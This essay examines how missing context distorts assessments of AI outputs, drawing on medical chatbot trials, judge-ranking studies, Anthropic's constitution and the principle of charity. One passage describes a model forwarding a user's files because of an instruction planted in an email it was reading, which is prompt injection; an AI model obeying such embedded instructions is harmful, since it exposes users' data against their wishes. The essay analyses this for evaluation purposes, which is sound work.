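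Many of the answers to incomplete messages may have been reasonable given what those messages contained. In such cases, the model's mistake was answering before asking for the missing information. A company that invites the public to ask medical questions should be responsible for that mistake, even if the user could have said more.

Developers can easily overlook missing context in testing. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their scores bore no relation to which scenarios real people found hard. The trial took place in autumn 2024, and much better models have appeared since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them would also do better.

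### When the test rules out questions

A test can also deprive a model of context by preventing it from asking questions. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, 60 written cases under varying conditions. They found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the emergencies. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect normal use, in which people and the chatbot exchange follow-up questions.

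The preprint *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) took up this objection, criticising the original test for making the chatbot choose one of four letters and for discouraging clarifying questions. In its tests of other models on similar cases, several that had chosen too low a level of urgency from the list recommended emergency care when answering in their own words. This is good evidence that the format distorted some verdicts. But the more natural format raised overall accuracy by only about six percentage points, and the preprint did not test ChatGPT Health.

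The Oxford trial is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's objection. The models in the trial could also ask follow-up questions, but they did worse in conversation than when they received the whole case at once. A written case that includes every symptom may therefore make a chatbot look better than it is, while a forced choice makes it look worse.

### Context that the assessor cannot see

An airline chatbot's refusal to say whether it is snowing in Chicago looks absurd to an assessor who has only a screenshot of it. Askell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the airline's system prompt tells the model not to discuss current weather conditions. A new employee given that instruction would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays, and would tell the customer that she couldn't discuss the weather. Under the constitution,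 the model should do the same.

In the most detailed example, a user says that she is a nurse and asks about medications and potential overdoses. The model cannot check this claim. How it should respond depends largely on the operator (the company that built a service on the model) and on what the model can learn from the operator's system prompt about who is likely to be asking.

| Operator's system prompt | What the constitution recommends |
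|---|---|
| None | Probably give the information clearly, perhaps with a caution about doses |
| The model works with medical teams in intensive care | Be more willing to give it |
| Users may be emotionally vulnerable | Be more cautious, and probably decline |
| Customer service or coding help for a non-medical business | Hesitate, and suggest better resources |
| A general assistant | Probably give it, perhaps with a message about safety and mental health |

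The version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* on the company's website in June 2026 gives the same advice.

The evidence-relative standard explains why the same question can call for different answers in different settings. Suppose that answering a real nurse does 1 unit of good, and that answering someone at risk of an overdose does 50 units of harm. The model should then answer only if less than about 2% of the people who send this message are at risk. That may well be true in a tool for intensive-care staff but not on a helpline for people in distress.

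Earlier turns can matter just as much. If a user sets up a role-play and asks the model to claim to be human for the rest of the conversation, an assessor who sees only the last exchange will mistake that claim for a lie. Tool results can matter too. The pharmacy's chatbot may tell an apparently healthy customer to avoid ibuprofen because its database has just returned a record of kidney disease.

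Missing context can also hide a fault. "Yes, you can take ibuprofen" looks like ordinary advice until the assessor learns that the database had just returned a prescription for warfarin. Similarly, a model might forward a user's files because of an instruction in an email it was reading. Askell and colleagues want the model to treat such instructions as information, not as commands. If the log does not separate the user's messages from the text of the email, the model would seem to have followed the user's own instruction.

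An instruction can explain an output without justifying it. If the pharmacy's system prompt forbade any mention of drug interactions, that would explain why the chatbot said yes, but the customer would still be in danger. Anthropic's constitution limits what operators can demand. By default, the model should always tell users what it cannot help with, and it should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. An assessor may reject these standards, and they are evidence only of how Anthropic wants its models to behave, not of how they do.

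### How context changes assessors' rankings

Malaviya and colleagues measured how much a judge's verdict depends on context. For each of the 1,881 queries that needed more context, language models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question might be whether the user has high blood pressure. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers as the context. Judges compared two models' responses to the query, either with this context or without it.

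The models wrote all the responses in the table below without context, so only the judges' information differs. Each cell gives the percentage of queries the first model won, then the percentage the second model won. The remaining queries were ties.

| Models | Model judges, no context | Model judges, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
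| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

The model judges changed their ranking of all three pairs, while the human judges changed none. One of those pairs, Claude and Llama, had been practically level. The human figures come from at most 100 queries per pair, so Gemini's nine-point lead without context amounts to about seven queries.

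In a further comparison, the models also had the context when they wrote their responses. People then preferred GPT-4o to Gemini by 53% to 33% and Gemma to Jamba by 49% to 34%, reversing both earlier rankings. This suggests that some models use context better than others. Because the responses were new, it does not show that people had misjudged the earlier ones.

Context also made judges agree more often. When only the judges had it, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among model judges and by 3 to 5 among people, though the increase among people could have been due to chance. Across the tests with context, the share of verdicts based on surface features such as style and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The context stated needs that judges could check, and when two responses differed in how many of them they met, people agreed with the majority verdict about 80% of the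 time.

Language models invented the context, and nobody knows what the original users wanted. The changes in ranking therefore show that verdicts depend on context, but not that the new verdicts are more accurate.

A judge who has more context than the model had can also be unfair. If a user with high blood pressure asks about coffee and the model, unaware of her condition, praises its antioxidants, the response serves her badly. A judge who marks it down for that is applying the fact-relative standard. To decide whether the response was reasonable, the judge should instead consider who might have sent the query and whether the model should have asked about the user's circumstances.

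### Charity and its limit

Philosophers of language use the principle of charity to interpret people who seem to be talking nonsense. W. V. Quine suggested in *Word and Object* (1960) that if a translation makes speakers look very silly, the translator has more likely made a mistake. Donald Davidson went further and argued that we cannot work out what people mean or believe unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true and fit together. Under this principle, an assessor should look for a context in which an AI system's odd output would make sense before calling it irrational.

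If assessors could excuse an output by imagining facts that would make it sensible, no output would count as irrational. For example, advice to walk to the car wash is sensible if the car is already there, and a confident yes about ibuprofen is sensible if the customer's doctor approved it yesterday.

How far an evaluator should excuse an output because of missing context depends on how likely that context is. Suppose an airline's chatbot refuses to answer a question about the weather. Suppose also that chatbots told not to discuss the weather refuse such questions 90% of the time, and that chatbots without that instruction refuse them by mistake 1% of the time. If one airline in 20 gives the instruction, the odds are almost 5 to 1 that it explains the refusal. If only one in 1,000 does, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the refusal was a mistake.

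An assessor who cannot read the system prompt can still test whether a hidden instruction explains a chatbot's refusal. If an airline's chatbot refuses a question about the weather because it was instructed not to discuss the weather, it should also refuse to discuss the weather in Denver, and should answer questions about baggage normally. If it does discuss the weather in Denver, the instruction probably doesn't exist.

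In 1973 Richard Grandy corrected the principle of charity by arguing that we should interpret people so that we can understand how they came to their beliefs, even if that means attributing a mistake to them. For a language model, the most understandable explanation is sometimes a statistical pattern, which explains the output without showing that it was reasonable. Assessors should be especially wary of charity when they have a stake in the verdict, as Anthropic did when it first called its models' beliefs about the hacked systems "arguably reasonable".

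### What an assessor needs to see

An assessor who has only a screenshot can often tell that an answer is incorrect. Before he calls it irrational, he needs to see:

- everything in the context window in its original order, including the system prompt, earlier turns, files and tool results, with a record of where each part came from;
- the model version, the date, and the tools the system could have used;
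- whom the service was for, and what its operator had led them to expect;
- what the user left out, and what it would have cost to ask her;
- the outputs from repeated runs, both with the original input and with the missing fact added.
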